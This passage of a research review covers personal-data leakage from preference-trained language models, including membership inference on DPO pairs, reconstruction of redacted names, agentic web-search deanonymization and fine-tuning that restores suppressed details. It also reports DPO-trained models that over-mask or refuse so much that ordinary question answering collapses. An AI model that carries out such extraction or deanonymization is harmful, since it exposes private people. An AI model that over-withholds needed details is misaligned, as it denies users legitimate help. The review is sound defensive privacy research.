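| DPO | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

An attacker could identify most of the pairs used in DPO but could do little better than guess when the developer used a reward model and PPO. The SFT scores don't show that SFT is safe for its own data, because the test covered the preference pairs, and SFT usually has a separate dataset. The attacker doesn't need the exact starting model. When the reference was a different-sized model from the same family, the score for whole pairs was still 0.86 to 0.88.

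The result was very different for film reviews, where the chosen answer was the more positive one. DPO pairs scored 0.77 with the smallest GPT-2 model, 0.56 with Mistral 7B and 0.50 with a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. Mistral distinguished chosen from rejected answers more than 90 percent of the time after a fifth of a pass through the data. Feng and colleagues suggest that large models learn such an easy rule without memorizing individual pairs. By the same reasoning, pairs where the vote had unusual or unpredictable reasons should be the easiest to recognize.

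A later test supports the finding for DPO. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness votes. An adapted version of PREMIA scored 0.80 after only 100 training steps. The training pairs and comparison pairs came from the same pool, so the attack couldn't succeed just by detecting a difference between two datasets. The test was small, with at most 100 training pairs in each of three runs.

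*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that differentially private fine-tuning, which adds noise during training, didn't sufficiently protect DPO models from this kind of attack. When the researchers trained on synthetic preference pairs instead, the attack did little better than chance.

### When the vote is the secret

Redaction leaves a person's choice between two answers in the record, and that choice can be private even if the text isn't. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who compares two answers to a politically charged question. The prompt and answers may be public or written by a model, but the choice can expose the person's beliefs.

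An attacker who has the prompt and both answers could guess which answer won the vote by checking which one DPO made relatively more likely. As with email addresses, though, a correct guess doesn't prove that the model memorized the vote. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ordinary DPO correctly predicted 64.8 percent of votes it hadn't trained on. Only a higher success rate on votes it had trained on would suggest memorization.

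The PrivDPO method adds randomness to how strongly each vote affects training and doesn't change the text. At a fairly strict privacy setting, the same model still predicted 63.6 percent of new votes. PrivDPO could therefore complement redaction, but it wouldn't protect Daniel's phone number, because it treats the prompt and both answers as public.

### Where redaction matters most

Redaction is most important for the answers used in SFT. SFT trains the chatbot to reproduce them, attackers have recovered email addresses from them, and reinforcement learning may leave much of what it memorized in place. Details that appear only in SFT prompts were a smaller risk in the direct tests, but the text that Barbero and colleagues extracted is a reason to redact them too.

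It is easy to detect whether a preference pair was used in DPO training, but no one appears to have published a test of whether real names or phone numbers can be recovered from a DPO model. The only similar test used invented file paths and recovered almost none of them. Until someone runs a fuller test, a cautious developer would treat the chosen answers in DPO pairs like SFT answers.

SFT and DPO often use the same text. Jiang and colleagues note that developers commonly fine-tune a chatbot on the chosen answers before starting DPO. The preference dataset then also serves as an SFT dataset, and the chatbot learns to reproduce answer A in full, including Daniel's number.

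Prompts for reinforcement learning carry a low but real risk, and pairs used only to train a reward model carry the least, provided the developer keeps the reward model private. Pappu and colleagues measured what reached the chatbot, but not what an attacker could learn by querying the reward model, which gave clearly different scores to the good and bad examples it had trained on.

The case for masking is therefore weakest for data that only a private reward model will use. Masking Daniel's pair in that data would hide the reason for his vote and do little to prevent the chatbot from leaking his number. The developer might still have to mask the pair for legal reasons or before publishing it. Masking protects Daniel more if answer A will also be an SFT target, because it removes his number from text that the chatbot would otherwise learn to write.

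## What still leaks after redaction

A chatbot can't learn Daniel's phone number from a dataset in which every copy of it is masked. But the detector may miss a copy, the chatbot may have learned the number from an earlier dataset, or a reader may work out who Daniel is from the words around the placeholders. Removing other people's details can also change how easily an attacker recovers Daniel's. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with supervised fine-tuning or further training on ordinary text, and none of the experiments trained a model on redacted votes.

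### Details the detector misses

A model learns from a missed name just as it would have without redaction. Suppose a person's surname appears 20 times in a dataset and the detector has a 90 percent chance of catching each mention, independent of the others. On average, the detector will miss two mentions, and it has an 88 percent chance of missing at least one.

Leaving two mentions in the data is still much safer than leaving 20. Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on European court judgments, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities, and found that a detail that appeared twice as often leaked about twice as often. At that rate, masking 18 of the 20 mentions would cut leaks of Daniel's surname by about 90 percent. Some details leaked even after appearing only once. People with unusual surnames may benefit less, because a detector that fails to recognize a name once may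 miss it all 20 times.

In the same study, Lukas and colleagues recovered 23 percent of the personal details from a GPT-2 model trained on the original judgments and none from one trained on redacted judgments. But the second result may miss some leaks, because they used the same software to redact the text and to decide what counted as a leaked detail. If the software missed a name in a judgment, it would probably miss the name again in the model's output. The researchers acknowledge this problem and conclude that redaction can't fully prevent leaks.

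Some private facts aren't identifiers, so a PII detector isn't designed to mark them. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) compares several ways to protect private training text. Redaction alone ranked poorly on privacy, partly because the detector left in facts such as invented medication names. This is a fair criticism of redaction as a defense for confidential business data, but it is weaker evidence about how well redaction hides people's names.

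### Filling in the blanks

An attacker who has a redacted document can try to restore what is missing. In the attack that Lukas and colleagues call reconstruction, the attacker uses the model to generate 64 continuations of the text before a gap and collects the names that appear in them. The attacker then tries each name in the gap and keeps the one that gives the whole passage the lowest perplexity. This restored 18 percent of the masked names in the court judgments, compared with 6 percent for an attack that used only the text before the gap.

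In the inference attack, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right answer. With 100 candidates, the attacker picked the right one 70 percent of the time. An employer who already suspects that one of 100 employees wrote a redacted complaint would be in a similar position.

In both attacks, the developer has trained on the original text and the attacker has a redacted copy, as in Furukawa and Oprea's strongest test. When Lukas and colleagues trained the model on redacted text instead, the success rate with 100 candidates fell to 1 percent, the same as random guessing. A developer can therefore largely block these attacks by training on the same redacted text it releases.

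Diffusion language models are particularly suited to filling gaps because they start from masked text and use the words on both sides of a gap, whereas most chatbots write from left to right. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned two of these models for *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), using 10,000 emails from Enron, an energy company whose messages became public during a US government investigation. One model, with 8 billion parameters, restored 40.5 percent of the addresses when given the emails with the addresses masked.

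An ordinary left-to-right model of similar size also leaked addresses. It revealed 35.9 percent of them when the attacker used only the preceding text, and more when the attacker also used the text after the gap. The rates are high partly because Wang and Asokan trained the models for five passes through the data to make memorization measurable.

Context can sometimes reveal redacted information even when the model has memorized nothing. Lukas and colleagues give the example of an email that hides the recipient's name but praises the homepage johndoe.com. They excluded cases that a model could solve before fine-tuning because they wanted to measure what training added. The person in the email is still exposed, though, whether the attacker uses memorized text or an obvious clue.

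### Identifying people without their names

Daniel's remark that he is the only vet in Ashcombe is a clue of this kind, and a language model with web search can follow it up in seconds. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) tested this risk on anonymized interviews about AI at work that Anthropic had published. Of 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned a publication. A model searched for those publications, and the author confirmed matches for six of the 24 interviews by comparing details such as methods, timelines and team members.

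Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the real participants, so the researchers couldn't tell how many people they had missed. They therefore created 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. They removed all personal names and kept the forum out of the search results.

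The five best model setups identified 47 to 48 percent of the people. For six setups, the answers the model rated as highly confident were right 89 to 97 percent of the time, so an attacker could discard most wrong guesses without checking them. Three models also identified 15 to 28 percent of the people without web search.

Wen and Li then masked named entities in a sample of the interviews in which models had identified the person. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3 percent of them. This figure doesn't apply to people in general, because the sample included only people who had a web page and whom a model could already identify, and a success by any of several models counted. The 3.4 percent from real interviews is probably closer to the risk for an ordinary chat user, though it counts only confirmed matches. Plausible false details worked better than masking and halved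 the models' average accuracy, but some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors.

A model can also learn indirect identifiers from redacted training text. *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (Boutet and Magnana, 2025) replaced the direct identifiers in 928 hospital discharge summaries with "X" and trained small BERT and GPT-2 models on the result. The models predicted more of the remaining indirect identifiers as training went on, though the increase was smaller than for models trained on text that also contained direct identifiers. The researchers counted a prediction even if the term appeared in the wrong place, so some of the predicted terms may be ordinary hospital vocabulary rather than memorized details about a patient.

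They then tried to remove what the models had learned, a process called unlearning. Their method resets a random half of the neurons in the model's last layer and retrains the model on the same records, without training it to predict any term on a list of identifiers. Thirteen passes through the data, about a fifth of the original training, removed nearly all the listed terms from BERT's predictions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words recovered fully if its original training text was unredacted, and almost fully if that text was redacted.

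The hard part of unlearning is listing the identifying phrases the model should forget. Software that could recognize "the only vet in Ashcombe" as an identifier could have masked the phrase before training. Unlearning is more useful to a hospital that has already trained a model and wants to share it without retraining from scratch.

### When other people's data change the risk

When a developer removes some people's email addresses from a training set at their request, some of the remaining addresses can become easier to extract, as Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*.

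In one experiment, researchers inserted real Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each one once, and fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on the result. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of unrelated web text and searched its output for the addresses. After removing every address they found from the training data, they fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data and repeated the same prompts. The retrained model produced addresses that had not appeared in the earlier output. The prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of removal and retraining.

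Removing a random 10 percent of the addresses also exposed new ones. Because retraining alone can change which addresses a model reveals, Borkar and colleagues trained five comparison models on the unchanged data. In every trial, the models trained after a removal revealed more distinct addresses than the comparison models did. The new addresses seem to have been close to leaking from the start, because they were already easier for the original model to predict than addresses that never leaked.

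Redacting more data can still reduce leakage overall. In another experiment, the researchers trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses. The model trained on all of them leaked 283, while the model trained on half leaked 57, or 80 percent fewer.

Adding addresses to the training data also tended to expose the ones already there. In 41 of 45 comparisons between a smaller and a larger dataset, the model trained on the larger one revealed more of the addresses that both contained. Thorough redaction should therefore lower the risk even for most people whose addresses the detector misses. Removing only a few addresses on request may not lower the risk for others, and may even cause the model to reveal someone else's address. The removal experiment always used the model's most likely next token, while the counts of 57 and 283 come from random sampling, so the sizes of the two effects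 aren't directly comparable.

Training on new text can also make a model reveal addresses that it didn't reveal just after training on them. Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases of this, which they call assisted memorization. When they removed later text that contained names from those addresses and repeated the training, the model revealed only 10 of the addresses.

This is an argument for redacting preference data even if the people in it face little risk. A preference dataset with many people named Daniel could help an attacker extract another Daniel's email address from an earlier dataset, and masking the name would remove the overlap. But the researchers tested only email addresses, which often contain the owner's name, while phone numbers don't. They also didn't test preference training.

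### Details the model already knows

Redacting preference data can't remove personal details the model learned in pretraining. Later training can make those details easier to extract, even if the training data contains no personal information. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested three chat models whose pretraining data apparently included the Enron emails. They trained each model with reinforcement learning on 1,052 questions about obscure facts, such as a little-known person's birthday. An answer earned the full reward if it contained the right fact.

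Before and after this training, the researchers gave the models the names of 200 Enron employees and asked for their email addresses. They also asked the models to list any Enron addresses they could produce.

| Model | Parameters | Found by name, before | Found by name, after | Listed unprompted, before | Listed unprompted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
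| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

To check whether the models had simply become better at guessing, Zhang and Mireshghallah included 100 invented employees with invented addresses as decoys. The models never produced a decoy address, but this is weak evidence against guessing. Each decoy combined a piece of a name with an arbitrary number, so a model that guessed from ordinary naming habits would never have produced one. The choice of real addresses is better evidence, because the researchers had excluded those that followed common patterns, such as a first and last name separated by a period. When DeepSeek listed addresses unprompted, the share that were real was 82 percent both before and after training.

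A developer could easily overlook the change. DeepSeek refused about 9 percent of the requests for a named person's address both before and after training, and the other two models refused only slightly less often afterward. Scores on a short general-knowledge test also stayed steady during training. These results support Borkar and colleagues' recommendation that privacy tests cover all the data in a model's history, because testing a chatbot only for details from its preference data would miss the Enron addresses.

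The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Zhang and Mireshghallah report each model's leakage at the point in training when it revealed the most addresses, which tends to make the increase look larger. The largest model leaked the most, but the three models also differ in design and pretraining data, so model size may not be the reason. The study covers one type of personal detail from one company whose emails have been public for years.

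It is also unclear whether ordinary preference training would do the same. The training rewarded these models for recalling obscure facts, whereas a reward model trained on votes may reward tone or clarity. The training also used no KL penalty, but in Pappu and colleagues' experiment with code, a weak penalty was associated with less memorized text. What the training rewards may therefore matter more than whether it uses reinforcement learning.

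### What differential privacy guarantees

Redaction changes the text, while differential privacy changes the training. The usual method limits how far each record can move the model at each step, then adds random noise. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record, $M$ the training procedure and $S$ any set of possible results. Training is differentially private if

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

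A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose that without Daniel's record, training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that reveals his phone number. Ignoring $\delta$, if $\varepsilon = 1$, including his record can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million. If $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is about 3,000 in a million, or 0.3 percent.

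The limit holds regardless of what the record contains or what the attacker knows. It applies even to a name that no detector would recognize or an identifying description such as "the only vet in Ashcombe." Redaction offers no such guarantee, because its protection depends on which details the detector finds and what a reader can infer from the rest.

But differential privacy usually protects individual records rather than all the records about one person. If Daniel's number appears in ten records, removing it changes all ten, and the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{10\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit on the chance of revealing his number rises from 2.7 in a million to 2.2 percent. With 40 records, the formula gives no useful limit.

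A developer using differential privacy can treat everything from one user as a single record, but that doesn't protect what other people write about the user. Lukas and colleagues distinguish between protecting who provided the data and protecting whom it is about. If several of Jane Doe's coworkers mention her cancer diagnosis, differential privacy hides whether any one of them contributed, but the model may still learn the diagnosis. Grouping records by subject would help, though it requires knowing whom each record is about. Szep and colleagues couldn't explore protection for whole patients because their hospital data weren't organized by patient.

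Redaction handles repeated information better, because once a detector recognizes Daniel's number, the software can mask all ten copies, whoever wrote them. The two methods have different weaknesses, so a developer can use both.

### How the two compare in practice

In 2023, Lukas and colleagues tested both methods on the court judgments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using $\varepsilon = 8$ for differential privacy.

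| Measure | Neither | Differential privacy | Redaction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Personal details extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Masked names restored | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Right answer chosen from 100 | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference (AUROC) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

Redaction hid the details it targeted better than differential privacy did, although the measurement problem with missed names makes this comparison less certain. It was worse at hiding whether a text was in the training data. An attacker could usually recognize a training sentence even after redaction, because most of its words were still there. Repetition probably explains part of the 3 percent that still leaked under differential privacy, since no detail that appeared only once leaked from those models.

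Redaction raised perplexity to 16, which overstates how much it harmed the model. The unprotected model's perplexity was 9 with personal details included and 14 with them masked, so most of the increase seems to come from the missing details rather than from worse language modeling.

Szep and colleagues' newer results are less encouraging for differential privacy. In their first-letter test on hospital discharge summaries, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model correctly completed an average of 46 names without differential privacy and 27 with it, but the number of distinct names fell only from 14 to 13. The model's score on its medical task fell slightly, from 0.719 to 0.701.

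The attacker recovered 29 distinct names from an 8-billion-parameter model, whether or not it was fine-tuned with differential privacy. The researchers conclude that the protection weakens as models grow. Another explanation is that there was little left to protect, because the same model completed 41 distinct names before any fine-tuning. Differential privacy limits what a model learns from the new records, but it can't stop the model from guessing common names or repeating what it learned earlier.

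Differential privacy reduced performance much more on smaller or different datasets. On 2,553 pathology reports, using it with $\varepsilon = 6$ lowered the model's score from 0.86 to 0.55, although the basic attack recovered no names even without it. On synthetic financial documents, accuracy fell from 87 to 75 percent, while correct name completions fell only from 3,601 to 3,563. The model had completed 3,402 names correctly before fine-tuning, so most of the apparent leakage was again probably guesswork.

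*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* compared redaction with differential privacy, which Szep and colleagues did not do. Differential privacy ranked fairly high on privacy but lower than most other methods on how much the model learned. Rewriting the private text with a language model generally fell between the extremes.

### Training on private synthetic data

A developer can also use differential privacy to create new training data. Yu and colleagues trained a text generator under differential privacy to invent prompts, then used noisy counts of the real prompts to select invented ones with a similar mix of topics. Using the noisy counts weakens the privacy guarantee slightly, but fine-tuning on the selected prompts does not weaken it further. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the invented prompts beat a fixed baseline in 67.8 percent of comparisons, compared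 with 68.9 percent with real prompts. When the researchers instead applied differential privacy directly to training on the real prompts and their answers, the figure was 60.7 percent. Each prompt counted as one record, so a person who wrote 40 prompts would have weaker protection.

Invented prompts still need new votes, but the method in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* also carries over the preferences in existing votes. It groups similar votes and learns a simple reward model for each group, both with differential privacy. A language model then writes five answers to each public prompt, and one of the reward models picks the best and worst to form a new pair.

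In a test with $\varepsilon = 4$, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat the reference answers 60 percent of the time after training on these synthetic pairs, compared with 59 percent after ordinary training on real pairs. But the figure fell to 42 percent when a Llama model, rather than a Qwen model, wrote the synthetic answers.

Synthetic pairs would keep Daniel's name, number and village out of the chatbot's training data, but they would probably also lose the specific reason for his vote. The reward models summarize the difference between two answers in only 20 numbers. Those numbers may reflect a preference for short or polite emails, but they are unlikely to record that Dr. Marsh's name belongs in the greeting and Daniel's at the end.

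## Training models to prefer masked text

Placeholders usually end up in preference pairs by accident, but developers can also add them on purpose. They pair a chosen answer that masks or omits personal details with a rejected answer that contains them, and DPO then trains the chatbot not to write such details. In most tests, models trained this way write fewer names. But the evidence suggests that the memorized details mostly remain in the model, and nobody appears to have tested whether these models still include personal details when a user needs them.

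### How the pairs work

Szep and colleagues built preference pairs from the documents they had used for fine-tuning. They moved a 150-token window through the text and looked for places where the next 20 tokens contained at least two personal details. The chosen answer was those 20 tokens with every detail masked, and the rejected answer was the original text. This produced 1,489 pairs from synthetic financial documents and 5,636 from hospital discharge summaries, all without human votes. During DPO, they also gave the model a standing instruction to withhold all personal information.

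Suppose one pair prefers "Dear Dr. NAME, could we" to "Dear Dr. Marsh, could we." The texts are identical up to the name, so the earlier tokens cancel in the DPO formula. The later tokens nearly cancel too. If $c$ is everything before the name, what remains is approximately

$$\text{loss} \approx -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{NAME} \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{NAME} \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{Marsh} \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{Marsh} \mid c)}\right)$$

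Training therefore acts almost entirely on the choice between the name and the placeholder. Because the masked answer is preferred in every pair, the formula for one-sided masking has no finite placeholder score at which learning would stop.

The loss can also fall without the placeholder becoming more likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, making "Marsh" 100 times less likely lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.49, as much as making NAME 100 times more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected answer can dominate training in this way, and that the loss can keep falling whatever happens to the chosen answer's probability.

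The chosen answer can even become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) cites earlier controlled experiments in which this happened with pairs that differed by only a few edits. In its own experiments, the number of edits was generally a poor predictor of the problem, and similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers was a better one. If both "Marsh" and NAME became less likely, other words would become more likely, perhaps including another doctor's name.

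### Results on names in fine-tuning data

Szep and colleagues compared DPO with differential privacy, an unlearning method called UnDial, and their regularization method. UnDial lowers the probability of selected details after fine-tuning, and the regularization method does much the same during fine-tuning. The table shows their main results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with the number of distinct names in parentheses. For the discharge summaries, the attacker also had each name's first letter.

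| Method | Financial documents: accuracy | Names recovered | Discharge summaries: task score | Names recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 87.2% | 3,601 (1,720) | 0.715 | 91 (15) |
| SFT, then DPO | 79.2% | 2,616 (1,167) | 0.708 | 31 (13) |
| SFT, then UnDial | 76.2% | 2,717 (1,323) | 0.673 | 31 (13) |
| Regularization | 81.1% | 3,297 (1,534) | 0.677 | 6,841 (142) |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 74.8% | 3,563 (1,767) | 0.699 | 30 (11) |

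DPO left the fewest recoverable names in the financial documents but lowered accuracy by eight points. On the discharge summaries, it made little difference in four of the five training runs, where the attacker recovered an average of 34 names after SFT and 31 after DPO. In the other run, which was unusual, DPO seems to have removed two-thirds of the leakage with almost no loss of accuracy. Across all five runs, the average number of distinct names recovered fell only from 14 to 13.

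The effect was much clearer in an 8-billion-parameter model. The attacker recovered 48 names after SFT and 3 after DPO, while the task score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. The base model had completed 83 names, so the count after DPO should have been near 83 if DPO had only erased what the model learned from the summaries. A count of 3 suggests that the model had largely stopped writing names in such places, including ones it could have guessed.

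The effect also depended heavily on the prompt, and a short change in wording nearly canceled it. In a broader test on the 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers counted every output that matched a name anywhere in the dataset. DPO lowered the count from 11,754 to 6,298. But when they presented the same text as part of a data-recovery task, the model produced 49,315 matches without DPO and 48,392 with it. The base model produced 49,153, so these totals don't measure memorization.

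Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2023) compared this kind of training with ordinary masking in *PrivacyMind*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on medical questions and answers, then measured what share of the output a detector marked as names, organizations or addresses. Replacing those details with typed placeholders in the training text lowered the share by 27 to 54 percent. Using DPO to train the models to prefer the cleaned answer to the original lowered it by only 4 to 14 percent. However, the DPO models' answers matched the references better in all six comparisons.

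The training text came from medical flashcards and reference articles, so many of the names were probably not private, and the result is weak evidence about leakage. It does suggest that a developer who can mask the text before fine-tuning shouldn't rely on DPO afterward instead.

### Chosen answers without placeholders

The chosen answer can also be rewritten without a placeholder. *Classifier-free guidance in LLMs Safety* (Smirnov, 2024) describes an entry that used rewritten answers and won second prize in a privacy challenge at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The organizers had fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations full of personal details, and entrants had to stop it from revealing such details, even ones that appeared earlier in the conversation.

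For each personal detail in an assistant's answer, Smirnov asked a language model to rewrite the answer, or the part of it starting at that detail. A detector discarded rewrites that still contained personal information. Smirnov used the remaining rewrites as the chosen answers and the originals as the rejected ones, then trained the model with ORPO, which combines SFT on the chosen answer with a penalty that trains the model to prefer it to the rejected one.

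On 50 test prompts, the detector found 246 personal details in the original model's answers. It found 4 after two passes through the training data and 11 after three. The model's score on a general-knowledge test rose slightly, from 42.9 percent to 45.7 percent after two passes and 44.3 percent after three.

These results show that the method can almost stop a chatbot from writing personal details, which is what the challenge rewarded. But it would serve Daniel badly, because Smirnov generated the replacements with instructions to leave out names and locations even if the user had already mentioned them. An email that correctly greeted Dr. Marsh would therefore be a rejected answer.

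### Mixing privacy pairs with ordinary votes

Yang and colleagues tested whether a developer could add privacy pairs to an ordinary preference dataset. Their method, P3M, starts with 500 pairs about helpfulness and 500 about harmlessness from Anthropic's public preference data. They added 0, 269, 538 or 1,076 synthetic pairs in which the rejected answer reveals an invented identifier and the chosen one doesn't. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on Gemma models with 270 million and 2 billion parameters.

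The 100 invented identifiers are canaries, artificial strings for measuring memorization. The canary score is the average log-probability the model assigns to an identifier's hidden tokens, given its beginning. A lower score means the model is less likely to complete the identifier. The last column gives the AUROC of the adapted PREMIA attack.

| Privacy pairs | Canary score, 270M | Canary score, 2B | Harmlessness accuracy, 270M | Harmlessness accuracy, 2B | AUROC, 2B |
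|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.95 | −7.35 | 0.461 | 0.444 | 0.804 |
| 269 | −9.49 | −11.76 | 0.441 | 0.431 | 0.608 |
| 538 | −9.71 | −12.62 | 0.436 | 0.431 | 0.629 |
| 1,076 | −10.64 | −31.91 | 0.427 | 0.489 | 0.596 |

Accuracy on helpfulness pairs hardly changed, staying between 0.579 and 0.588 in the small model and between 0.598 and 0.616 in the larger one. Harmlessness accuracy fell steadily in the small model but not in the larger one. Every harmlessness score is below 0.5, worse than chance, so neither pattern is strong evidence of how much performance a well-trained chatbot would lose.

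Training with privacy pairs pushed the canary scores far below those of the model trained without them, which had never seen any of the identifiers. The drop therefore shows that DPO suppressed the identifiers, as it should when they appear only in rejected answers, rather than that it reduced memorization. In the 2-billion-parameter model, a score of −7.35 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 1,600 per token, and −31.91 to about 1 in 70 trillion.

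To test whether privacy pairs reduce memorization, the researchers would first have to make a model memorize some identifiers, for example through SFT, and then train it on the pairs. They would also need to test identifiers that appear in no training data. If both sets became less likely by the same amount, the model would have learned to avoid that kind of string. If only the trained identifiers became less likely, it would have learned which specific strings to avoid, which is itself a form of memorization.

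The fall in AUROC is also misleading, because people whose votes were in the ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness data were about as exposed as before. Yang and colleagues report separate results for each kind of pair. With 1,076 privacy pairs, the attack scored 0.806 on the helpfulness pairs and 0.813 on the harmlessness pairs, compared with 0.815 and 0.795 without privacy pairs.

The overall score fell largely because the attack's test set now included privacy pairs, on which the attack did no better than chance. Privacy pairs made up about half the training pool at that setting. If the test set had the same mix, a quarter of the comparisons would be between ordinary pairs, where the attack scores 0.81, and a quarter between privacy pairs, where it scores 0.49. The other half would compare an ordinary pair with a privacy pair, and if privacy pairs always received higher attack scores,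 the attack would be right in half of those comparisons. The average would be 0.58, close to the reported 0.596.

With fewer privacy pairs, the attack scored somewhat lower on ordinary pairs, between 0.659 and 0.767. Some of these tests had as few as 17 training pairs, so the differences could easily be noise.

### Whether the details are still there

A more direct test is to try to recover the suppressed details. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on personal details from the Enron emails, then tried 19 ways of making it unlearn them. Their DPO versions trained the model to prefer a substitute answer, such as an apology for not knowing, over the real detail. The results below are for plain DPO, applied to 20 percent of the details and tested on those same details. The comparison model was never trained on the emails.

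| Attack | Before DPO | After DPO | Never trained on the emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 14.5% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Question with worked examples | 29.9% | 30.6% | 5.0% |
| Question after fine-tuning on 50 examples | 60.6% | 66.0% | 13.1% |

After DPO, a few examples in the prompt were enough to restore the original leakage, and brief fine-tuning restored much more than an untrained model could guess. A developer who tested only direct questions would wrongly conclude that DPO had removed everything. The attacker fine-tuned for ten passes after DPO and only three before it, so the rise from 60.6 to 66.0 percent doesn't mean DPO made leakage worse.

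The results were almost the same for the other 80 percent of the details, though DPO had never targeted them. The model had evidently learned to refuse this kind of question, which also explains why examples of answered questions could reverse the effect.

These pairs used substitute answers instead of placeholders, so the percentages may not apply to masked text. But the mechanism is the same, so an attacker with a chatbot's weights, or access to a service for fine-tuning it, should be able to weaken the suppression.

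### Whether suppression can reveal membership

Strong suppression could itself expose what was in the training data. Suppose an attacker has 100 possible phone numbers for Daniel, and the chatbot's training data included the real one in a rejected answer. If DPO made that number far less likely than the other 99, the attacker could identify it by its low probability.

Researchers have measured this problem in unlearning. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark of unlearning methods, found that most of them reveal which texts were in the training data. Some remove too little, while others make the texts so improbable that they stand out. The methods that consistently overcorrected had AUROC scores above 0.7. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) lists stock refusals and extreme jumps in perplexity among signs that can identify deleted data.

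Refusals can make protected people even easier to identify. *Learning to Refuse* (2024) trains models to answer questions about them with sentences such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about NAME," with the person's real name in place of NAME. If the chatbot answers questions about everyone else normally, anyone can find the protected people by trying a list of names.

Nobody appears to have run such a test on a model trained to prefer masked text. The closest evidence is the near-chance AUROC for Yang and colleagues' privacy pairs, between 0.469 and 0.539. It suggests that DPO affected the training pairs and the unused pairs about equally, which would protect Daniel because all 100 numbers would become less likely together. But the same identifier could appear several times in their data, and they don't say whether the unused pairs contained identifiers that had appeared elsewhere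 in the model's training. Their attack also relied on unusually high scores for whole pairs, not on unusually low probabilities for identifiers.

### When the user needs the details

These studies' measurements mostly can't detect a chatbot that withholds too much. Szep and colleagues scored follow-up plans against references in which they had masked all detected personal details, so writing a placeholder there didn't lower a model's score. Yang and colleagues had their models rank existing answers, not write new ones. Smirnov's general-knowledge test doesn't require personal details.

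Szep and colleagues found that DPO could produce "excessive token masking" when the learning rate was 0.000005 or higher. They used lower rates for their final models but don't report how often those models wrote placeholders, so the size of the risk after DPO at the recommended settings is unknown. They do report that SFT on the masked follow-up plans raised the number of placeholders in the output from 1,788 to 4,507.

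Related experiments show over-withholding more clearly. In the *PrivUn* test, applying DPO to a fifth of the personal details lowered the model's score on ordinary questions about news articles from 27.4 to 10.0. Applying it to half of them lowered the score to zero. Scores on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge barely changed in either case, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage.

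*ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer paraphrases to passages it had memorized. The training cut book copying from 15.6 to 1.6 percent of test passages, and the model's success at reproducing famous texts on request from 26.5 to 1.5 percent. It suppressed exact recall whether or not the copying was wanted.

They reduced the problem by adding an instruction to the system prompt that either allowed or forbade copying. Half the time, the prompt allowed copying and they reversed the pair, so that the memorized passage became the chosen answer. They also mixed in ordinary preference pairs. In a version of Llama already trained to follow instructions, recall of famous texts barely changed when copying was allowed, from 28.0 to 27.5 percent. When copying was forbidden, reproduction of web passages fell from 19.9 to 7.6 percent.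 The researchers conclude that the model still has the text in memory. Smirnov reversed pairs in the same way, under an instruction to share personal data, but didn't test whether the model then shared the right details.

A single setting for all personal information wouldn't be enough for Daniel's request, because the email needs his doctor's name and his own number but shouldn't contain another patient's. *It Takes Two* (2026) presents a method that trains models both to complete the task and to disclose no more than it requires, and reports that it meets both goals together more often than the methods it was compared with. *POLAR-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle private information, offers some evidence that models can do both. Several models protected nearly everything but were only moderately useful or worse, while others, including GPT-5.4 and the open-weight GLM-5.1, scored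 high on both privacy and usefulness. The benchmark doesn't test the effect of masked pairs.

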